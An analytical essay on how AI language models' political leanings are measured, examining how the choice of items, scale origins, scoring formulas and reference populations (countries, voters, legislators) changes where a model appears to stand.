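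Even the last version can imply something. In an old joke, a ship's captain writes in the log that the mate was drunk, and the mate retaliates by writing that the captain was sober. The mate's entry is true, but readers assume somebody had a reason to record it. Similarly, an author who gives only the American average implies that it is the one that matters. Adding the average of country B, which lies on the other side of the model, would weaken that implication. A disclaimer might too, but readers can skip one more easily than they can skip half of the result.

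### Whether readers keep the two apart

The coordinate view depends on readers being able to learn where an average lies without concluding that things ought to be there. Bear and Knobe's work on the idea of the normal, discussed earlier, provides some of the best evidence on this, and it is less damaging to the view than it first seems.

The study already described, in which separate groups gave average, ideal and normal amounts, had 92 participants. Some of its results were:

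| Domain | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Lies told a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 34.6% | 3.5% | 16.0% |
| Middle-school students bullied | 27.6% | 2.3% | 27.3% |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |

For television, lies and cheating, what people considered normal was a substantial part of the way from the average to the ideal. For bullying it was close to the average, and for late doctors it was slightly worse than the average. The mix of average and ideal in people's idea of normal therefore varies a lot, and an author who calls a position "normal" cannot predict which sense readers will understand.

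Reports on AI contain the word "normal" less often than words of degree, such as "far" or "slightly". Bear and Knobe tested such words by asking 101 other people whether various amounts were large or small. The dividing line between large and small amounts of television was 3.83 hours, just below the estimated average of 4. Across the 20 domains, people's ideals detectably influenced the dividing line, but the average influenced it far more.

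Their most useful experiment for this question involved an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar". They showed 302 people pictures of 100 stagnars for one second each, with a grade from A to F for how well it worked. The average length and the best length varied separately. People who were then asked to produce a normal stagnar moved its length toward the best length. Those asked to produce an average one kept the statistics separate from the ideal, and if anything moved the length slightly the other way.

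These experiments show that what people consider good affects what they call normal. A hidden verdict would require the reverse effect, in which someone reads that a model is left of the average and concludes that it should move right. Bear and Knobe say they did not test for this reverse effect, although they think it may occur.

Research on children comes closer. Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho ran the experiment on music in Heyes's review, and the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* describes it in more detail. They invented two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, who differed in their music, food, games and toys. Children aged 4 to 13 disapproved of members who behaved like the other group. This disapproval weakened with age, and adults did not show it.

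The wording also affected the children's reactions, which were less negative when the researchers had said "This one listens to this kind of music" instead of "Hibbles listen to this kind of music". If adults react even slightly in the same way, "Americans think" may sound more like a rule than "62% of the people surveyed chose". This is a guess, but an author can easily use the second wording in case it is right.

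Music and toys are different from opinions about taxes, so Roberts, Ho and Gelman (2021), in *Should Individuals Think Like Their Group?*, ran three further studies on beliefs, with 303 participants (adults and children aged 4 to 9). Overall, participants tended to disapprove of people whose beliefs differed from their group's, but how strongly depended on age and the kind of belief. Younger children did not show this tendency for facts or ideologies, perhaps because they cared more about who was right.

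*Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites a survey of 30 European countries on questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid taxes. Adults who thought a behaviour was common also tended to think it more justifiable. But this may be because people who approve of tax dodging know more tax dodgers, or want to believe that everybody does it.

Tworek and Cimpian proposed an explanation and tested it in five studies with 629 children and adults. People tend to explain a custom by something inherent in it. For example, they think that lovers give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, and overlook how the custom arose. If the custom exists because roses are beautiful, it seems good to follow it. Similarly, a reader who assumes that Americans average 3.6 because it is a sensible level of support might see that average as a standard. They would have less reason to if they attributed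 it to history, the state of the economy in 2024 and the wording of the question.

Adults can evidently distinguish an average from an ideal, at least when the word is "average" and the object is as unfamiliar as a stagnar. They do so less reliably when the word is "normal", especially when they are judging political opinions. Cowles and Knobe cite an experiment in which people's judgments of how normal a political view was depended partly on whether they approved of it.

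### Quetelet's average man

People who work with averages professionally have made the same mistake. In the 1830s, the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet began to apply the statistics of astronomy to human beings. Astronomers who measure a star's position several times get slightly different results, so they take the average as the best estimate of its true position and treat the deviations as errors. As Cowles and Knobe point out, the bell-shaped "normal curve" originally described these errors of observation, not anything in nature.

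Quetelet found the same curve in people. The chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers, for example, clustered around an average of just under 40 inches. He compared the pattern to thousands of rather clumsy measurements of one statue. In this view, nature aims at the "average man" and individual people are imperfect copies. He wrote that a person with all the average qualities of the time would represent everything great, good and beautiful.

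The comparison between soldiers and a star fails because a star has a true position that a measurement can miss. If soldiers' chests average 40 inches, a 44-inch chest is not an error. Similarly, a model that answers 4 where the public averages 3.6 has made an error only if its task was to estimate the public's answer.

Later in the century Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, used much the same statistics but considered average intelligence mediocre and something to improve on. Quetelet admired the average, so neither man could have got his verdict from the statistics alone. This logically supports the coordinate view, though it also shows how readily intelligent people add their own verdicts. The statistician Karl Pearson complained in 1920 that the name "normal curve" led people to believe that all other curves were somehow abnormal.

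The confusion lasted well into the age of opinion polls. According to Cowles and Knobe, pollsters in the early and middle twentieth century built "the average American" partly out of values that people associated with being American. Researchers who now compare a chatbot with the average American have much better data, but readers may still understand the phrase in its older sense.

### An experiment on reports about AI

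None of these studies tested people who read reports about the values of AI systems, and findings about tools or toys can't settle how such readers behave. An experiment on them would be cheap to run. Researchers would tell every participant that a chatbot answers 4 on the five-point question about income differences. Half the participants would read that the average answer in the chatbot's home country is 3.6, and half that it is 4.4. Everyone would then say what the chatbot's answer ought to be.

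If readers treat the average as a coordinate, both groups should give the same reply on average, since neither has learned anything about the merits of redistribution. If they treat it as a target, their replies should follow it. The researchers could calculate the pull of the reference point like this:

pull = (average reply of the 4.4 group − average reply of the 3.6 group) / (4.4 − 3.6)

The pull would be 0 if readers ignored the average when deciding where the chatbot ought to be, and 1 if their replies followed it completely. If the groups replied 3.9 and 3.7, the pull would be 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

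People's estimates drift toward almost any number they have just seen, so another pair of groups should see 3.6 or 4.4 as the average answer to an unrelated question. The shift in those groups' replies would show how much of the effect comes from the number alone. Some participants will also believe, on reflection, that a chatbot should match its country's average, so their replies would follow it for a reason they can state. The researchers should therefore ask everyone at the end whether they hold this belief. Those who say no but still follow the average would be the most revealing, because they would be relying on a premise they reject.

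The researchers could also vary the wording, telling some participants that the chatbot is "0.4 above the average", others that it is "0.4 above normal" and others that it has "a left-wing bias of 0.4". (The direction would change for the other country.) The stagnar experiment suggests that "average" would have the weakest pull. If the pull vanished with that wording, authors could follow the coordinate view just by choosing their words well. If some pull remained, they would also have to do something else, such as report several reference points side by side.

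### From a coordinate to a target

A developer can also turn a coordinate into a standard, gradually and without holding any opinion about what the reference point means. A team might first record each new model's distance from the American average only to monitor for sudden shifts. Then it has to choose between two versions that are equally good at everything else, and it picks the one closer to the average. That choice introduces the verdict that closer is better, although the team may see it as tidying up. Later, somebody adds the distance to the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible.

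In its simplest form, the objective could be the squared distance from the reference point:

loss = (model score − reference point)²

If the model scores 4 and country A's average is 3.6, the loss is 0.4² = 0.16. If training moves the score to 3.7, the loss falls to 0.1² = 0.01, and the team sees an improvement. Measured from country B's average of 4.4, the loss rises from the same 0.16 to 0.7² = 0.49. The formula contains the same subtraction as before, but training now changes the model to make the difference smaller, so the premise that the model ought to answer as country A does has in effect become an instruction.

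Buyers can have a similar effect. A vendor who expects American agencies to ask for bias test results has a reason to bring those results close to zero.

The number also becomes less informative once developers train toward it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. A model trained on survey questions may learn to give average answers to them but keep its old lean in conversation. When Graham and colleagues retrained a model, its alignment score rose while its open answers got much worse. Santurkar and colleagues warned against indiscriminately optimising models for their dataset for related reasons.

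A coordinate can still be used to set targets. People set their heating to 20 degrees Celsius because that is comfortable, and they feel no pull toward zero. A developer could likewise measure from the American average and decide that the model should stay 0.4 points to the left of it, stay within half a point on either side, or give no opinion at all. Each of these targets needs a reason, and so does a target of zero, though zero is easier to adopt without one because the measurement already supplies that number.

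## Where a scale's zero comes from

A team that trains a model toward zero is training it toward wherever the scale's designer happened to put zero. On most political questionnaires, that point results from the choice of items and the scoring formula, not from anyone's judgment that it is a sensible position to hold.

### The choice of items

Suppose a questionnaire has ten items, each with one left-wing and one right-wing answer. A left answer counts as −1 and a right answer as +1, and the score is the average. (Higher numbers are now further right, unlike in the earlier example.) A model that gives the left answer to seven items scores:

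(3 − 7) / 10 = −0.4

Four of those seven items propose a higher minimum wage, free school meals, a tax on second homes and longer parental leave. The designer then replaces them with a cap on all salaries, state ownership of supermarkets, a ban on second homes and the abolition of inheritance. The model rejects all four, so it now gives three left answers and seven right ones:

(7 − 3) / 10 = +0.4

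The model's score has moved from the left to the right, although its positions haven't changed. It would still support a higher minimum wage, but the questionnaire no longer includes that item. Neither list contains a mistake, and a designer who wanted a particular headline could get it just by choosing the items.

Comparing the model with the public solves only part of the problem. Suppose half the public gives the left answer to each original item, which puts the public at 0, but only a tenth does so on each of the four new ones. On the second questionnaire, the average person gives 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 3.4 left answers and 6.6 right ones, for a score of +0.32. The model moves from 0.4 to the left of the public to 0.08 to the right of it, because the swap removed items on which the model stood to the left of most people and added items that nearly everyone rejects.

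In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 agreed that people who are able to work but refuse to should not expect society's support. It also agreed that government should take more responsibility for ensuring that everyone is provided for. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing. Plenty of voters would agree with both, so their score would depend on which of the two items the designer included.

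The Washington Post's test of chatbots has the same weakness, although it scores arguments instead of agreement. In the replication described earlier, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell from the Post's 80.0% to 34.0% without the instructions, and then to 15.8% without the fringe questions.

The replication shows that the instructions and the questions both matter a great deal, but not which matters more. The instructions, which came first, account for 46.0 percentage points of the fall and the questions for 18.2, but the second step had less left to remove. The first step cut the figure by 57.5%, and the second cut what remained by 53.5%. If the questions had gone first and had cut the figure by the same proportion, they would have accounted for about 43 points and the instructions for about 21.

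The percentages are consistent with 51 left-only answers out of 150 before the last cut and 15 out of 95 after it. If those counts are right, about 65% of GPT-5.5's answers to the discarded questions were left-only, compared with 16% of its answers to the rest. To score zero on the question about conquering territory, a model would have to argue for conquest as often as against it.

### Statistical scales

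Political scientists have long known that some items are harder to agree with than others. Their usual remedy is item response theory, a family of statistical models that place people and items on the same line. A common version gives the probability that a person agrees with an item as:

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

Here t is the person's position, b is the item's position, and a is how sharply the item separates people on either side of b. If t = 1, b = 0 and a = 1, the probability that the person agrees is 0.73.

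This helps with the invented questionnaire. Nearly everyone rejects state ownership of supermarkets, so that item would get an extreme position, and the model's rejection of it would give little evidence about whether the model is moderately left-wing or right-wing. If the two questionnaires share enough items, the model's estimated position should stay roughly the same.

The method still cannot supply a zero, because the formula contains only the difference between t and b. If a researcher adds 5 to both, the person is at 6 and the item at 5, but the probability of agreement is still 0.73. The same is true for every person and item, so no number of answers can show which version is correct. *Ideal Point MRP*, a chapter of an online book, calls this "additive aliasing", and *On the Identifiability of the Bafumi et. al. Ideal Point Model* describes it as a base point that the data do not determine.

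The scale's unit and direction are as arbitrary as its zero. The predictions stay the same if we double a and halve every distance between a person and an item, or if we reverse the signs of a and of both positions. We therefore can't tell from the answers alone which end of the line is the left.

Researchers set the zero by convention, often by subtracting the sample's average position from each score so that the average respondent is at zero. The sample then serves as the reference population, although a reader who sees only the finished scale may mistake its zero for a statistical result. If the researchers had surveyed more Democrats, the zero would be further left.

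*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses several of these conventions to compare 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. It puts models and Supreme Court justices on one scale by fixing Antonin Scalia on the conservative side and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the liberal side. Every model placed on this scale came out to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderate conservatives, and some were close to the centre.

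For voters, they used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which people's answers vary most. This method normally puts zero at the average of everyone in the data, in this case about 60,000 survey respondents and 41 models. On that scale, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2, and every model had a negative score. The models that gave the most liberal answers as voters were not the ones that gave the most liberal rulings as judges, so more than the zero changed between the two scales. (GLM 5 Turbo, for example, was among the most liberal voters and among the judges nearest the centre.)

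In a third version, the average strong Democrat was at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1. The midpoint between them was 0.5, but the median voter was at about 0.30. A model at 0.4 would be to the left of the partisan midpoint and to the right of the median voter, so a reporter could correctly describe it as left or right of center. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the phrase "political bias" for this reason. The phrase usually means a departure from neutrality, and they point out that nobody has defined political neutrality well.

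The Inglehart–Welzel map of cultural values raises the same problem. It uses answers to the World Values Survey to place countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) also places models on this map. When asked to answer as a typical human, Google's Gemma 4 31B landed among the countries of Catholic Europe.

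Nothing about religion or authority makes one mixture of answers the natural zero for either axis of the map. If the zero is the average of the countries surveyed, as is usual for maps of this kind, then adding several devout countries would move all the others toward the secular end. Sweden would score as more secular even if its people were just as religious as before. A model therefore could not avoid taking sides by adopting the values at the point where the axes cross.

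### The origin of the Political Compass

The Political Compass has an origin too, although none of its 62 statements offers a middle answer. A respondent therefore reaches the origin only if their left-wing answers cancel their right-wing ones and their libertarian answers cancel their authoritarian ones.

According to the reconstruction by Debevc and colleagues, 18 statements count toward the website's economic coordinate and 43 toward its social one. The remaining statement, on whether a free market requires limits on monopolies by multinationals, affects neither.

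Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a scoring formula from earlier research. Each answer has a weight, and the coordinates are:

economic = (sum of economic weights) / 8 + 0.38

social = (sum of social weights) / 19.5 + 2.41

Without the constants, someone who now scores zero on the social axis would score −2.41, on the libertarian side. But the constant has no meaning on its own, because raising the weights of all four answers to an item and lowering the constant to match would leave every respondent's score unchanged. (Statistical scales lack a zero for the same reason.) The position of the origin depends on the whole formula, so we can't conclude from the constant alone that the test's owners pushed everyone toward authoritarianism.

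In the reconstruction, someone who picks every answer at random lands, on average, exactly at the centre of the Political Compass. The centre could also be the average position of some public, but Debevc and colleagues see no reason to assume this. They also note that the test dates from 2001 and has apparently changed little since, while the issues that divide people have changed.

A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", also ignores the questions, but it scores about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks like a firm belief in authority. Its answers cancel out on the economic axis because agreement moves the score left on half of the items and right on the other half. The social items split 12 to 31, so constant disagreement adds up to a large score.

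Small changes to the questionnaire also move models relative to the origin. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the English statements by translating them into German and back, intending to keep their meaning. Four of their five models moved 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right on the economic axis. They collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so the wording may not explain the whole shift.

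Translation had an even larger effect on GPT-3.5. It scored −5.65 on the economic axis and −3.87 on the social axis in English, but −0.87 and 0.31 in French. A researcher who had used only the French version would have classified it as centrist. But GPT-3.5 also answered less consistently in French than the other models did. Its answers to two French translations of the same statements had a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for the others. Its position near the origin in French may partly reflect a weaker grasp of the questions.

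### A measure that uses survey items

Faulborn and colleagues think researchers should not rely on the Political Compass alone. Its owners have published little about how they developed or tested the statements. Some of the statements are loaded, and one is about astrology. Faulborn's team therefore took items on political leaning from the World Values Survey and devised a new measure.

They first sort statements into left-wing and right-wing ones, and classify each of a model's answers as agreement, disagreement or neutral. For each side, they subtract the share of disagreement from the share of agreement. The final score is:

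score = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements, disagrees with 20% and is neutral on the rest. Its net agreement with the left is 0.4. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its net agreement with the right is −0.2. Its score is (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.3, on a scale from −1 for the left to 1 for the right.

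This zero has a clearer meaning than the origin of the Political Compass. A model scores 0 when its net agreement with both sides is the same. A model that agrees with everything scores (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, so a tendency to agree no longer looks like a political position. Faulborn and colleagues intend this, since they do not count a model that supports both sides as biased. But a model that is neutral on every statement also scores 0, and a model that answers at random scores 0 on average.

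The measure also depends on its items. To test whether a model would support the other side too, Faulborn and colleagues had GPT-4 write a political opposite of each statement. One original statement is that it is good to have a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections. Its opposite is that it is crucial to have a democratic leader who works with parliament and is accountable to the people. The second is much easier to agree with than the first. If the first counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, most conservatives in a democracy would score as left-wing on both, because they would reject the first and accept the second.

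Eleven models from 2023 and early 2024 were given the survey items and the Political Compass statements in 30 different wordings. No model was clearly on the right, and tuned models were to the left of their base versions. GPT-4 was close to the centre. GPT-3.5 was well to the left, though the Political Compass exaggerated its lean.

The base models all averaged around zero, but this does not show that they treat the two sides alike, because the estimates were very uncertain. One base version of Meta's Llama was moderately left-wing when prompted to "give your opinion" on a statement and strongly right-wing when prompted to "please respond". Faulborn and colleagues are therefore too generous in calling the base models "relatively unbiased".

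### What a middle answer can mean

Middle answers from people are ambiguous as well. Suppose three people choose 3 out of 5 on whether government should reduce income differences. One thinks the current level of redistribution is about right. Another strongly wants more equality but also has a strong fear that higher taxes would destroy jobs. The third has never thought about it. All three get the same score, but only the first holds a moderate view, which is a political position like any other.

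Some respondents may miss the middle of a scale. On the World Values Survey's income item, where the midpoint is 5.5, a person who wants the middle may well choose 5, which counts as a slight preference for equality.

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) draw on research with human respondents suggesting that middle options make answers more ambiguous instead of more neutral. They conclude that offering "maybe" is not the same as letting someone decline to answer. They let models write freely about 105 statements and sorted the replies into four degrees of agreement and a separate category for declining. They analysed whether a model answered at all before estimating which way its answers leaned.

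The ready-made models in the study, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama, often avoided political questions instead of taking a side. A researcher who scored each refusal as a middle answer would have reported that these models held centrist views, when they had mostly declined to state any. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

A total near the middle of the scale is even harder to interpret than a single middle answer. Aldahoul and colleagues describe voters who look moderate because they have no opinions, mostly moderate opinions, or strong opinions on both sides that cancel out. Political scientists disagree about which is most common. One group concluded that most apparent moderates hold centrist positions on individual issues. Another replied that this result came from the first group's statistical model, and that a mixture of strong opinions describes most American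 voters better.

Aldahoul and colleagues think that language models resemble voters who hold a mix of liberal and conservative opinions. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion, but strongly conservative ones on policing, so a user who asks it only about policing will not get moderate answers.

Their overall measure of inconsistency is less convincing. They coded each of 46 answers as −1 if it was liberal and +1 if it was conservative, and calculated how much each respondent's answers varied. The variance was about 0.79 for the median voter and 0.60 for the average model. But when only two answers are possible, the variance follows directly from the average:

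variance = 1 − average²

Both versions of the invented questionnaire give a variance of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Anyone whose average is 0 must have a variance of 1, the highest possible. The variance therefore depends only on how far a respondent's average is from the centre, and adds no information about which answers produced that average. A person who supports mild proposals from both parties and rejects the radical ones would get the same result as someone who wants to abolish both income tax and private schools. The comparison of separate issues is better evidence because it shows where a model's answers are liberal and where they are conservative.

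In the Washington Post's results, two models have the same net lean but gave very different answers. The table uses the percentages in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and its last column is the percentage of left-only answers minus the percentage of right-only ones.

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides | Net lean to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
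| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 |

Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced" of the six. Their net figures are equally close to zero, but Gemini presented both sides in nearly every answer, while Grok gave only one side in almost three quarters of its answers and changed sides from question to question. The Decoder reports that on trans rights Grok gave only the right-leaning position, which matches Elon Musk's. People who want a chatbot to present both sides have good reason to prefer Gemini, but they couldn't tell that from the net figure.

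### Noise at the origin

A model can also end up at zero because its answers have nothing to do with politics. Language models often favour an option because of its place in the list or the letter next to it. To keep this bias out of their results, Debevc and colleagues presented the options in both orders, with the letters or numbers also in both orders, and averaged the results. Under this method, a model that always picks the first option chooses "strongly disagree" half the time and "strongly agree" the other half, so averaging places it at the origin.

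This removes the false authoritarian score of +4.36 but replaces it with a false centrist one. (A model that always chooses "agree", wherever the word appears, can still score away from the origin.) Debevc and colleagues warn that a position near the origin does not prove centrism.

They found a probable example among the eight open models they tested. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the origin even when they told it to answer as a libertarian or an authoritarian, of the left or of the right. They then looked at individual answers and counted how often each model chose one of the two strong options, and how often its answer pointed in the left-libertarian direction. A model that ignores the questions should get 50% on the second measure. These are the results for the economic items:

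| Model and instruction | Strong options | Answers pointing left |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no role | 79% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B, no role | 61% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to be a centrist | 21% | 64% |

The small model mostly gave strong answers, but they pointed left exactly as often as chance would predict, and it showed no sign of responding to the questions. Nobody would call a person who answered this way a moderate. The large model gave much milder answers when told to be a centrist, which is closer to what "centrist" usually means, although most of its answers still pointed left. A developer who rewarded closeness to the origin would have preferred the small model.

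The same problem affects comparisons between models of different sizes. Larger models tend to be further from the origin, but Debevc and colleagues point out that this may be because they are better at answering the questions, rather than because they are more ideological. The small model might lean left as well if it could read the statements properly.

When Aldahoul and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions, the base version of Mistral Nemo chose whichever option came first, "support" or "oppose", on every item. Averaging the two orders would have placed it exactly at the political centre, so they left it out. The three base models they kept were also mostly near the centre, but they gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time, so a habit of picking the first option cannot explain their position.

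Researchers can also add noise by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Abels and colleagues explain that a higher temperature spreads the probability over more of the options, which tends to pull the average answer toward the middle of the scale. Suppose a model gives the options from 1 to 5 probabilities of 5, 5, 10, 60 and 20%, for an average of 3.85. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the average to about 3.5, and raising it further would bring the average ever closer to 3. The model would look more centrist only because it was answering more randomly.

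Steering is a useful check on a score near zero. Without a role, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis. It scored +6.94 when Debevc and colleagues told it to answer as a supporter of laissez-faire, and −7.42 when they told it to answer as a Marxist. To move that far in both directions, it had to respond to the content of the statements. If a model near the origin passes the same test, its position is much less likely to be noise, and a researcher can then check whether the score comes from mild answers or from strong ones that cancel out.

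## What changes when the reference population changes

A researcher who distrusts a questionnaire's zero can measure from a population instead. But "the population" can mean many things, and somebody has to answer at least five questions before there is a number to subtract:

- Which countries does it include?
- Does it cover all adults, or only the people who use the model?
- Does it consist of voters, or of the legislators they elect?
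- In which year did these people give their answers?
- If there are several countries, does each country count equally, or each person?

### Choices that look like housekeeping

Missing data often determines which countries are included. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared 12 models with countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map and kept only countries with complete data on all ten of its questions. That left 88 countries, compared with 107 in an earlier study, mainly because several European countries had gaps in their data. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, kept countries with gaps. In their data, the missing answers were mostly to sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies, so requiring complete data would have removed the societies that interested them most. Both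 rules change the average, although neither looks like a decision about values.

The choice between all adults and users as the reference population matters when users differ from other adults. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), in *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, report Pew surveys of 25 countries from 2025. In Germany, 30% of people aged 40 and over said that using marijuana is morally unacceptable, against 15% of younger adults and 25% of all adults. Suppose that 70% of a chatbot's German users are under 40, and that users think like other Germans of their age. Then 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 30 = 19.5% of users would call marijuana use unacceptable. A model that calls it unacceptable in 22% of its replies does so less often than German adults but more often than its own users. A government buying a chatbot to serve every citizen has good reason to compare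 it with all adults, while a company that wants to know whether its customers will find the chatbot preachy should compare it with those customers.

Even the survey year can be unclear. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) labels each wave of surveys with its last year. The figures for 2022 come from interviews held between 2017 and 2022, so the interviews in two countries may have been five years apart.

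### One answer and six reference points

Homosexuality divides the 25 countries more than almost anything else in the Pew surveys. The share who call it morally unacceptable is 5% in Sweden, 39% in the United States, 59% in India and 96% in Nigeria. Nguyen and Ahmad asked GPT-4o the World Values Survey's question about homosexuality, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), with 30 different wordings of the instructions. It answered 10 every time. A national average can equal 10 only if everyone in the country answers 10, so changing the reference country changes how far GPT-4o is from the public average but cannot make it less accepting than that average.

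(The instructions told GPT-4o to answer as "an average human being" or something similar. As an imitation of the average human, 10 is wrong whichever country one has in mind, since some people object to homosexuality even in Sweden.)

The sign can flip only if the model's answer lies between the populations' answers. Gambling is a better example of this, and reasonable people disagree about it too. Suppose 600 of a model's 1,000 replies, or 60%, call gambling morally unacceptable. The table compares this rate with the Pew results for four countries and with two averages of those results. A plus sign means the model's rate is higher than the population's.

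| Reference population | Call gambling unacceptable | Model's distance in points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 29% | +31 |
| Germany | 32% | +28 |
| All four, each country counting equally | 51% | +9 |
| *The sign flips here* | | |
| Brazil | 61% | −1 |
| All four, each person counting equally | 70% | −10 |
| India | 83% | −23 |

The equal-country average is (29 + 32 + 61 + 83) / 4 = 51.25. For the other average, I assumed rounded populations of 340 million for the United States, 80 million for Germany, 210 million for Brazil and 1,450 million for India:

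(340 × 29 + 80 × 32 + 210 × 61 + 1,450 × 83) / 2,080 = 70

The same model is stricter than the average country but more lenient than the average person. India accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two averages. Without it, the equal-country average would be 41% and the population-weighted average 40%. The two averages diverge when the most populous countries hold unusual views.

If each of Pew's 25 countries counts equally, one German has about as much influence on the average as 18 Indians. If people count equally, seven tenths of the average comes from India, and it would move by no more than three points even if every German changed their mind. Counting countries equally suits a comparison of countries, such as Wightman and colleagues' European study, while weighting by population suits an estimate of how a chatbot's answers would strike a randomly chosen person. Neither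 average describes the world, because the 25 countries do not include China.

The midpoint also depends on whether it is a mean or a median. Pew usually summarises its countries by the median, the figure for the country in the middle of the ranking. On homosexuality, the median of the 25 countries is 28%, but the mean is higher, at 35%, because a few countries have very high figures. A model at 30% would be above the median and below the mean.

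Comparisons between models also depend on the reference population, at least when researchers score models by their closeness to it. Suppose a second model condemns gambling in 40% of its replies. It is closer to Americans and Germans, while the first model is closer to Brazilians and Indians, so which model gets the higher alignment score would depend on the country.

### Legislators and voters in Switzerland

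In Barmettler's Swiss study, described earlier, the reference changed from legislators to parties and voters, but several other things changed at the same time:

| | Questionnaire | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 66 | 8 |
| Comparison | Answers of 184 legislators | Party recommendations and popular results |
| Questions | 67 policy questions | 48 real votes, 2021–2026 |
| Arguments shown | For and against | None in the main version |
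| Answer options | Four | Yes or no |
| Result | Left of the average legislator | Closest to the centre parties |

Barmettler selected nine models for the referendums but excluded one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 98% of the questions in the main version. The other eight agreed with the popular result on 60.4% (Grok) to 97.9% (GPT-5.4) of the votes.

The study can't show that models are to the left of Swiss politicians but close to Swiss voters, because the questions and answer options changed along with the reference population. Barmettler thinks the type of question mattered most, because models may endorse progressive principles but be less likely to endorse a bill with costs attached. The contrast between principles and bills is less sharp than this suggests, since one item on the questionnaire proposes a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, which is as concrete as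 many bills.

Grok's votes support a related explanation. It voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91% of those where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where yes was the conservative one. A model that tends to reject change in either direction will disagree most with parties that propose a lot of it. In Switzerland, the left recommends change more often than other parties do, so such a model will agree less with the left without being more right-wing.

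The rate of agreement with voters is also hard to interpret. It does not show whether a model was to the left or the right of the voters when it disagreed with them, and it counts a narrow win the same as a landslide. The winning side's share ranged from 50.4% to 84.1%, and a model that matches a 50.4% result disagrees with almost half the voters. On votes where the winning side had at most 55%, one of the models agreed with it only 38.5% of the time.

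The models' training data may also have included the vote results. Barmettler compared agreement on votes held before and after each model's release and found no significant drop. But the paper gives figures for only two models, and each had only eight later votes, too few to rule out a moderate effect. GPT-5.4's near-perfect record is therefore weak evidence that it shares the values of Swiss voters.

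A cleaner test would keep the questions and change only the people. The questionnaire comes from Smartvote, a website that shows Swiss voters which candidates share their views and that gave 2.1 million recommendations in 2023. Researchers could compare the models with the legislators and with the website's users on the same 67 questions and four answer options. Any difference between the two comparisons could not then come from the questions, though the users are not a random sample of voters. Giving the models the questionnaire again with only yes and no as options would show how much the answer format affects the results.

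### What persists across three parliaments

Some results hold across countries. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, to remove persuasive language. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with conservative and far-right parties.

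The researchers also placed the models on a common map. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists rate European parties on an economic axis from left to right and a cultural axis from libertarian to traditional. Chen and colleagues worked out how the parties' votes predict these ratings and applied the same formula to the models' votes. Every country's map showed the models around the centre-left, but with different neighbours:

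| Country | Parties near the models |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Progressive parties on economics; moderate and Christian parties on culture |
| Norway | Labour, the Socialist Left, the Greens and the far-left Red party |
| Spain | The Socialists and two Catalan nationalist parties |

So a Dutch journalist could report that the models have the cultural views of Christian democrats, while a Norwegian journalist could report that they belong with the socialists. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models have liberal-progressive cultural values in general. Their Dutch map does not fit this conclusion well. On its cultural axis, where higher scores are more traditional, the models score about 5 to 6 and the progressive parties score 1 to 2.

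The agreement with the left may also come from a general tendency to vote in favor of motions. A model that votes for nearly every motion will agree most with parties that do the same, which may be opposition parties that risk little by voting in favor. The rates of agreement alone cannot rule this out.

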